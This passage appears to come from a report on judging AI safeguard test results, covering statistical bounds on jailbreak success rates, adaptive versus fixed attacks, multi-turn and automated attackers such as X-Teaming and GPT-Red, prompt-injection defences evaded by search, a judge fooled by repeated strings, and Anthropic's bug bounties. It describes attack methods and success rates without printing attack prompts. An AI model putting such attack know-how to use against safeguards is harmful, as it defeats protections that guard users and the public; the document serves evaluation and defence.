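A test with a few successes also gives an upper bound on the success rate, about 4.7/*n* for one success and about 6.3/*n* for two. It is better to set the acceptable rate before testing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* does this for tests of model capabilities, treating the claim that a model falls below a safety threshold as a hypothesis to test. With the same approach, a developer that wants to claim that attacks on its safeguards succeed less than 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 tries without a success.

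All of this assumes that tries are independent, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

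Whether the correction applies to FAR.AI's test depends on the claim. The team sampled all 23 core blocks evenly, so 1,000 is a fair count for a claim about combinations of those blocks. For a claim about jailbreak strategies in general, the 23 blocks are a small, non-random sample.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI converts its results into a dollar cost by modelling an attacker who tests combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and runs the rest on about 100 requests to confirm that they meet the 75% threshold. The cost is roughly the price per attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations the attacker tries before finding one that works.

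| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The cost figures change a lot with the method. An attacker who skips the first screening would pay $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5 in the four fields where it failed, and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, while the table gives $206. The $24 figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

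Timm and colleagues point out a flaw in the simpler calculation. Ten jailbreaks may be ten separate weaknesses or ten versions of one idea, and an attacker will take longer to stumble on a single idea than on any one of ten. Their fuller method therefore discounts combinations that share most of their building blocks. The press release doesn't apply this discount, and describes the 448 jailbreaks found on Grok 4.5 as "distinct".

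When the team varied its assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not, so the ranking is safer to quote.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three. A search with no successes has no average cost per success, so FAR.AI calculates as if about three combinations in the sample had worked. The team says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But this is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If one combination in 333 works, an attacker who spends a third of the $14,200 still has about a 28% chance of finding one.

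### Attacks from a different source

The rule of three covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In FAR.AI's results on Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search produced 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries, a rate of 1.8% with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.8%. The expert, using the same building blocks on the same model, succeeded with 231 of 500, or 46%. The interval was correct for random combinations, but the expert's success rate was more than 16 times its upper bound.

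Kaur states formally that a clean result on prompts drawn from one distribution places no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two. Suppose a safeguard fails only against one kind of attack, which makes up a millionth of the test distribution. The test will almost certainly find no failures, but an attacker who uses only that attack will succeed every time.

Evidence that the test prompts resemble real attacks could help link a low attack success rate to robustness to misuse. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is weak evidence about misuse, because most of those users were not attacking anything, and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle the question.

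Attackers also choose methods that work, so the mismatch will usually favour them. For the best-defended models, the important difference is that attackers adapt, which FAR.AI's tests left out. According to the interview notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Davies reports that his team at AISI has succeeded against every frontier model it tested, though with increasing effort. FAR.AI calls its clean results "not a certificate of safety" in its announcement.

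### The evidential ceiling

The strength of a clean result depends on what it needs to rule out. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under *H*₁, the model has an elevated harm rate *p*ᵤ. Under *H*₀, it has an acceptable rate *p*ₛ = *r* × *p*ᵤ, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio Λ measures the evidence from a result and equals the chance of that result under *H*₁ divided by its chance under *H*₀. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the odds after the test.

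For a test with no harmful outputs in *n* independent tries, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. There is one ceiling for shifts towards acceptable risk and another for shifts towards unacceptable risk. The first is the relevant one for a safety claim, and a benchmark reaches it when it elicits no harmful outputs. This ceiling is |log₂ Λ₀| bits, and each bit halves the odds that the risk is unacceptable. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it.

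AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. For a benchmark of that size, if the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, Λ₀ is about 0.07, so a clean result is strong evidence, cutting the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and a clean result barely changes the odds, because a model at either rate would often produce no harmful output on 520 prompts.

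A tester needs about −ln *τ* / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)] clean tries to reduce the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were. Kaur's figures below use an acceptable rate that is half the elevated one.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
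| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. These suites can support claims about harms that occur about once in a hundred tries, but they are far too small to support claims about rare ones. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tries. Under that limit, a clean benchmark result cannot even halve the odds that a model has an elevated rate of harm if that rate is below about one in 70,000. For rates that low, a developer would need another kind of evidence.

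The right *τ* depends on the stakes. Kaur sets it at 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and *O*₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse and starts from even odds needs the hundredfold reduction in the table's last row.

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output, but this finding is easy to misread. With 520 prompts and *r* at one half, it holds when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, one harmful output is also evidence for the safer hypothesis. For example, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 tries, so seeing only one suggests a lower rate. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with the clean result being the stronger evidence,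 only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

For misuse, the weak point is the choice of *H*₀. Kaur's example treats a success rate of 0.5% per try as acceptable, but an attacker with 500 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. To rule out success by a patient attacker, a developer has to set both rates much lower, and the required numbers soon become impractical toward the right of the table.

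Better attacks can provide more evidence per test. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with *q*₁ and *q*₀, the chances that a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns give less than 3.17 bits in total. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates, which can't be determined from an ASR reported for one model.

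An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial. Counting the messages as 100 separate trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A tester also has to measure *q*₁, which requires a model already known to be vulnerable.

The two vulnerable models in FAR.AI's test can serve as a comparison for Sol. If Sol had been as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 1.8% of random combinations working, the chance of no successes in 1,000 tries would have been about one in 80 million. The result is therefore very strong evidence that Sol resists these attacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. It is much weaker evidence against a success rate of 0.1%, because at that rate there would still be a 37% chance of no successes in 1,000 tries.

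### Predicting many tries from a few

Real attackers can make more tries than testers can, so some methods estimate the success rate over many tries from a smaller sample. The simplest uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the average success rate per try and *N* is the number of tries. This treats every request as equally hard. Suppose nine requests in ten never work and the tenth works 10% of the time. The average success rate is 1% per try, so the formula predicts that 63% of requests will succeed within 100 tries, when only 10% can.

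Best-of-*N* scaling avoids this assumption by measuring the curve. The tester makes up to *N* tries at each request, counts the request as broken if any try succeeds, and records how the share of broken requests grows with *N*. Fitting a curve to those points gives an estimate for larger *N*. One candidate is the power law −ln(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*).

In an invented example, 2% of requests succeed on the first try and 10% within ten. The equal-difficulty formula predicts 18% within ten, so it doesn't fit. A power law through the two measured points gives about 26% at 100 tries, 45% at 1,000 and 62% at 10,000. A developer that published only the first-try figure would report 2% for a system that might comply with most requests from someone persistent enough. But two points can't show whether the curve flattens out, for instance because some requests never work. The tester should measure the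 success rate at the largest *N* it can, leave that result out of the fit, and check the prediction against it.

Fitting a best-of-*N* scaling curve requires some successful attacks. Forecasting rare behaviours can work without any, because it uses the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer. A developer can estimate that probability from the model's internal numbers, even when it is one in a million. The tester then measures how the highest probability in the sample grows with sample size.

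Suppose the most effective prompt's chance of success is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continued, the most effective of a million prompts would succeed about one time in a hundred. Yet the model might have refused all 10,000 test prompts, for an attack success rate of zero.

Estimating such small probabilities is difficult. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) proposes a way to do it for a single prompt. A model writes its answer piece by piece, so the possible answers form a branching tree. The paper's algorithm uses the model's internal features to explore the branches most likely to turn harmful first, which produces useful lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer more efficiently. A lower bound can show that a prompt is more dangerous than its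 clean test results suggest, but it can't show that the prompt is safe.

Outside testers usually can't see the internal numbers, so it is mostly developers who can do this kind of forecasting. Both forecasting and best-of-*N* scaling assume that later attempts will resemble the sampled ones. A forecast may be accurate for a million prompts of the kind already tested and still fail to account for an attacker who finds a new kind of prompt on the tenth attempt.

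## Checking whether the automated attacks were strong enough

A low attack success rate can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the attacks were weak, and running more of the same attacks doesn't show which. Researchers faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before they faced it with chatbots.

### How image-classifier defences fell

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers spent years proposing defences against such pictures, called adversarial examples. Often they tested a new defence only against fixed or fairly weak attacks and published a good result, and somebody soon broke the defence with a stronger attack.

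*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, sets a higher standard. The tester builds an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and subject only to the limits in the threat model. By this standard, if the developer then changes the defence, for example by retuning its classifiers, it has no adaptive result for the released product until someone adapts the attack to the new version.

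Even the best existing attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers have adapted every existing attack, and its settings, to existing defences, so it may work badly against a new one. Some defences hid the signal that attack software follows to find a mistake, so the software failed even though there were as many adversarial examples as before. The paper calls resistance to attacks not adapted to the defence necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warns that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

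Researchers increasingly tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but these tests could still overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks. Their own attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what had originally been claimed.

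The attacks required no new tools and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required. Readers of a test report that calls an attack "adaptive" therefore also need to know what the tester changed and why.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a tool that could do part of the job. People still had to break earlier adaptive attacks into reusable parts, but the tool searched for the combination that best fitted each defence. In tests on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard testing tool on ten models, and did about as well or better on the rest.

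### Single-digit rates and 30-minute attackers

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. On benchmarks, automated attacks had succeeded against defences of this kind close to 0% of the time.

Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per harmful request and could take as many turns as time allowed. Up to three people tried each request. An attack counted as successful only if two people, and then a language-model judge, agreed that it had worked. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks with default settings, each limited to a single turn.

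The table gives the share of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark on which the attackers succeeded.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure.

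In the DERTA row, no single attack succeeded on more than 35% of the requests, but together the attacks succeeded on 68%, because different attacks worked on different requests. A developer that reported only its strongest attack would have made the risk look about half as large. The 2018 paper on image classifiers had already recommended scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

The automated attack success rates didn't even rank the defences in the same order as human red-teaming. Automated attacks succeeded less often against CYGNET than against RR, but human red-teamers broke CYGNET more often. A buyer who relied on the automated figures might have picked the defence that was weaker against people.

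The experiment can't show why the people did better, because they differed from the software in several ways at once. They could hold a conversation, change a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are, and hand a failed request to a colleague. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn. The people also cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks. Li and colleagues caution against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

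Li and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model, then asked the red-teamers to recover answers to 43 questions from it. After 240 hours of work, the red-teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate against any of the four defences in the table. Li and colleagues suggest the lower rate may be because the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity. So a human test can also be too weak for the harm in question.

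### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2020 exercise for language models. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper is on the programme of USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. The team argues that testing had got worse. Many papers on language-model defences reused a fixed set of old attacks, and those that used automated search usually ran a generic method without adapting it to the defence.

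They chose 12 recent defences of four kinds. Three add or reword instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four place a separate filter around the model, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, they picked whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

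For eight configurations, the team also ran a fixed attack on the same tasks, which shows the effect of adapting the attack. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which the model uses tools such as email. The adaptive attacker was a search program that could query each system up to 800 times per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
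|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini with every defence tested and with no added defence. A new filter tested on that model with that attack would therefore have appeared to stop every attempt, even if it blocked nothing. The adaptive search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of the same tasks, and its successes on GPT-5 Mini typically took between 38 and 110 queries.

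PIGuard resisted the attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

The search also succeeded more often when it had information about the defence. Against MELON, on the model Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the team gave it full knowledge of the MELON paper and code.

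Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. The team tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks: RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method. A trained attacker model had success rates of 98% and 100% against them on HarmBench. Only these two results bear directly on misuse, and they cover each defence on its own, without the monitoring and account bans that a large developer adds.

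Nasr and colleagues also didn't try to measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they let the search program see the filters' confidence scores, which ordinary users usually can't. A defence that failed their tests might still resist novices with ordinary accounts, but a developer would need separate evidence to claim this, and the low query counts are some evidence against it.

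### The human competition

The team also ran an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants defeated every challenge. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it processed their attacks, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place.

Most individual submissions failed. On a GPT-5 Mini challenge protected by Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked, depending on how much reasoning the model did. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 0.2% success rate per submission for a system that somebody had broken.

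In 29 scenarios the competition overlapped with the automated search, which allowed a comparison.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |

Two other participants tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the search.

The first row compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and many weak attackers together can succeed where any one of them would probably fail. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot between runs and that restarting it several times would probably have helped. They add that participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, which makes individuals harder to compare.

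The comparison gives a rough measure of how much evidence a clean automated result provides. People broke all 29 scenarios, so all 29 were vulnerable, and the search missed 31% of them. Suppose a tester thinks a similar scenario has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. If one run of the search finds nothing, the odds of a vulnerability fall from 1 to about 0.31, which is a 24% chance. A clean result from the best participant would leave about a 20% chance. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, so its failure there would leave the chance at 50%.

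More runs of the automated search would help only if it missed different scenarios each time. Its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but people went on to break the scenarios it couldn't. Someone who saw only the search results might have concluded from the plateau that no weaknesses remained.

### What the paper asks of future tests

Nasr and colleagues want developers of defences to stop treating a small fixed test set as evidence of robustness. They observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. They recommend automated adaptive attacks, but only as a minimum standard. If developers build defences to beat one attack program, that program's failure will be weaker evidence about other attackers. In their view, a test can never prove that a defence works and can at most "*fail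 to prove that the defense is broken*".

They also want human attackers to get full details of the defence. Academics who can't afford a competition should spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack.

The paper's last warning is that an attack program learning from an automated judge's scores may learn to raise them without achieving the harm. One of the team's attackers did this by repeating a string many times, so the team checked successful attacks by hand. Such checks can correct a success rate that is too high, but they can't recover the search budget wasted on fooling the judge. If reviewers reject most of the successes, the low rate that remains may be due to a misdirected search rather than a strong defence.

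### Automated attackers that hold a conversation

Li and colleagues had to compare people with automated single-turn attacks because few automated multi-turn attacks existed. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues built one that uses several language models to plan a conversation, conduct it, score each reply and revise the approach when the target resists.

X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded far more often than single-turn attacks. On HarmBench, two well-known single-turn methods each had a success rate of 3.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while X-Teaming reached 67.9%. Against GPT-4o, the same two methods had rates of 12.5% and 39.0%, and X-Teaming reached 94.3%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current products, but they show how much the success rate for the same model can depend on the choice of attack.

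One of the targets was a version of Llama 3 8B given extra safety training against multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack, an earlier automated attack from the same researchers who made the training data, succeeded on 21.4% of requests, while X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%. The training had taught the model to resist a familiar style of conversation, so testing with that style overstated the protection.

The number of plans and turns allowed also mattered. With its standard settings, X-Teaming tried ten plans per request and up to seven turns per conversation, and had success rates of 85% to 98% on the models other than Claude. When Rahman and colleagues allowed 50 plans and ten turns, the rate reached 100% on several of these models, though they measured it on a different part of the benchmark. They had already used the higher limits for the Claude figure. The language model GPT-4o judged whether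 attacks succeeded. It agreed with HarmBench's own classifiers 84.5% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but judging errors on that scale could not plausibly explain a jump from 21% to 92%.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the most striking result in favour of automated attackers. OpenAI tested its trained attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The scenarios were different from those used to train GPT-Red.

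*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), the research paper behind the announcement, gives results for weaker attackers on the same scenarios. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which was trained in this kind of revision, did best.

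The 13% human figure appears to be an average over individual human attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. Pooling attempts this way makes people look stronger than averaging does, so the 13% doesn't contradict the 100% that Nasr and colleagues reported. Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find kinds of attack it never tried.

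GPT-Red's failures are weaker evidence about misuse partly because, according to Wallace and colleagues, it has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. They could score many of their prompt-injection tasks with a simple program, such as one that checks whether the target revealed a PIN, but for jailbreaks they had to use a written rubric to score how close an answer came to the most harmful one possible. Rubric scores are harder to learn from, which is probably another reason the evidence is weaker.

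OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red's later failures to break the model are weaker evidence of robustness. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind a user types into the chat, but a model should be expected to resist an attacker it has trained against. OpenAI therefore held some of the strongest attacks and some whole kinds of task out of training, and on these the defence rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Those sets were deliberately hard, so they overstate everyday risk, but they are better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure.

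The paper also reports that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a dataset of human-written prompt injections. This was still a static test, because people wrote the attacks in an earlier competition and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Like GPT-Red, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) suggests that software can match skilled attackers. It reports that a fully automated attack, run from accounts exempt from bans, found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on the Constitutional Classifiers.

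### Do testers need people, or only better attackers?

Some readers take this record to show that human attackers are indispensable, and Nasr and colleagues lean this way for now. In their study, people broke every scenario and the automated attacks did not. People can also invent kinds of attack that no program was built to search for, and a developer cannot know in advance which kinds the programs will miss.

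Others think an attack's strength depends on whether the attacker adapts and what resources it has. They think people have outperformed software because testers let people adapt while the software replayed old attacks. Three pieces of evidence support this view.

The clearest evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues, who compared two ways of using the same number of queries. One attacker made independent attempts, and the other saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both attackers were the same language model, with no human involved. The attacker that could revise had the higher success rate, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

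Results for one defence support the same conclusion. The RR defence in Li and colleagues' table is a form of Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues later attacked with a trained model. On HarmBench requests, automated single-turn attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time, people with 30 minutes each succeeded 51.7% of the time, and the trained attacker succeeded 100% of the time. The two studies may have used different model versions and judges, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, it is hard to argue from this case that only a human could break the defence.

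Finally, the people in these studies varied in skill. Of the three who tried all 29 scenarios, two did worse than a single run of the automated search, and the third beat it by about two scenarios.

Software, as well as people, can find new kinds of attack. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Other researchers found the same class independently at about the same time. This one example doesn't show that software will find every class that people would.

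On balance, the evidence suggests that adaptation and budget explain why some tests are stronger than others. Developers may still need human testers, though, because none of these studies compared automated attacks with skilled jailbreakers, at similar access and effort, on a current model with all its misuse safeguards active. Until a study does, an automated test that finds no successful attacks remains weak evidence that a model can withstand skilled people.

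The two views also lead to different spending decisions. If people are indispensable, a developer whose automated tests found no problems should spend any additional money on experts. If adaptation is what matters, it might do better to give the software more runs, more turns and more information about the safeguards. An inexpensive way to choose is to test the software on a few targets that experts have already jailbroken and see how many it breaks unaided.

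### Checks on an automated test

A reader can usually judge an automated test by looking in its report for answers to a few questions. A missing answer should lower confidence in the result about as much as a bad one.

- Did the same attacks, with the same budget, break a system known to be weak? If they also scored near zero on an undefended or older model, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, the low rate says nothing about the safeguards.
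- Did the attacker see the system's responses and change its approach? If it replayed a list, the result covers people who copy published attacks and don't adjust them.
- Did the tester design the attack for these safeguards, and run it again after the last change to them? The report should say what the tester changed and why.
- How did the success rate grow with the number of attempts? If it was still rising when the budget ran out, the final figure is too low for a more patient attacker. If it had levelled off, the program may have reached its own limit, and a different attacker may still get through.
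- Could the attack run over several turns? Single-turn tests have missed much of what multi-turn attackers found.
- Did the tester try several kinds of attack, and count a request as broken if any of them worked? Reporting only the strongest one can hide half the failures.
- Did the developer train the model or its classifiers on attacks from the same source? If so, the reader should look for results on attacks and topics that the developer kept out of training.
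- Did people read the successes and a sample of the failures? Without this, nobody knows whether the attacker was searching for harmful answers or for flaws in the judge.
- Did the attacks seek the harm that the claim is about, or something else, such as prompt injection?
- Has the attacker matched skilled people on this target or a similar one? If it hasn't, a claim about skilled jailbreakers needs a human test as well, and that test has to be strong enough in its own right.

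## Designing a human red-team test and reading its result

The strength of a human red-team test depends largely on choices the developer makes before testing begins. Anthropic has documented these choices in unusual detail for its Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output filters that guard its Claude models.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test and a human one. According to Anthropic's 2025 blog post of the same name about the work, the automated test used 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut their success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In the human test, a bug bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak.

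The human and automated tests evaluated different systems. People attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The automated test used a later version that covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Claiming that a usable system had survived 3,000 hours of human attack would wrongly combine the human testing of the prototype with the small increase in refusals of the later version.

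In February 2025 Anthropic opened a red-team test on chemical weapons to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline case.

### Whom to recruit

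In its call for testers, *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic asked for experienced AI security researchers and people who had already found jailbreaks. One of its own models scored most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and most of those invited had jailbroken models before.

Sharma and colleagues count a participant as active once they have sent 15 queries and the classifiers have blocked them three times. Fewer than half of those invited met even this low threshold. A reader would also want to know how the hours were divided among participants, because 183 people spending 16 hours each is a different test from 20 people spending 150 hours each.

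If a developer recruits red-teamers for their jailbreaking skill, the test supports a claim about skilled jailbreakers. It provides little evidence about trained chemists or biologists, who might recognise a useful fragment that a jailbreaker would throw away. Screening recruits for ethics is sensible, but the developer then has to assume that malicious people are no more skilled than the honest people who passed.

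As with automated attacks, a developer should check that its recruits can break a system known to be weak. Anthropic's later tests included something close to this check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that bounty participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in an older design, then found no universal jailbreak in its successor.

### Pay and prizes

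The bounty program offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. That may not attract skilled people with other offers, particularly since most participants could expect to earn nothing.

Prizes also affect what people look for. The bounty program rewarded any answer with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had more incentive to continue. The successor's bounty raised the maximum to $35,000 and added 5% for each answer that had at least three-quarters of the detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones.

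That change makes a failure to find universal jailbreaks stronger evidence of robustness, but it weakens any conclusion about narrow jailbreaks because participants had less reason to report them. A developer that claims robustness to misuse by domain experts, who may need only a few answers, should pay well for narrow jailbreaks too.

### What 3,000 clean hours can show

Nobody timed the bounty's participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into fixed blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. They chose the block length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an average estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that people may overstate their own hours, so the headline figure of 3,000 is more cautious.

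The rule of three applies to hours as well as to tries. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is e^(−*λH*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*H*. If people find none in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on *λ* is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 more hours would yield about four on average.

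The public demonstration yielded one universal jailbreak, or two counting the borderline case. The bounty found none, but with counts this low, the two results are compatible even if the two systems were equally strong. Treating the bounty as evidence that no universal jailbreak existed was reading too much into it.

The same bound can test a claim about one attacker. A person working full-time for eight weeks has 320 hours. After 3,000 clean hours, the worst-case chance that such a person succeeds is 27%, if he is as skilled as the average tester. Lowering it to 5% would take almost 19,000 clean hours. A novice should do worse than the testers, which helps the developer, but the calculation doesn't measure how much worse.

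### Why hours of unequal skill don't add up

This calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak. Suppose newcomers with no chance of success put in 2,900 of the 3,000 hours, and experts who find one universal jailbreak per 100 hours on average put in the other 100. The test would still find no universal jailbreak 37% of the time. The next 3,700 hours would yield about one jailbreak if they came from the same mix of people, but about 37 if they all came from experts, roughly ten times the calculated upper bound.

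The developer in this example tested its system against experts for only 100 hours. The bound on the experts' jailbreak rate is 3/100 per hour, or one jailbreak every 33 hours. The other 2,900 hours make the headline result look more impressive but add no information about experts.

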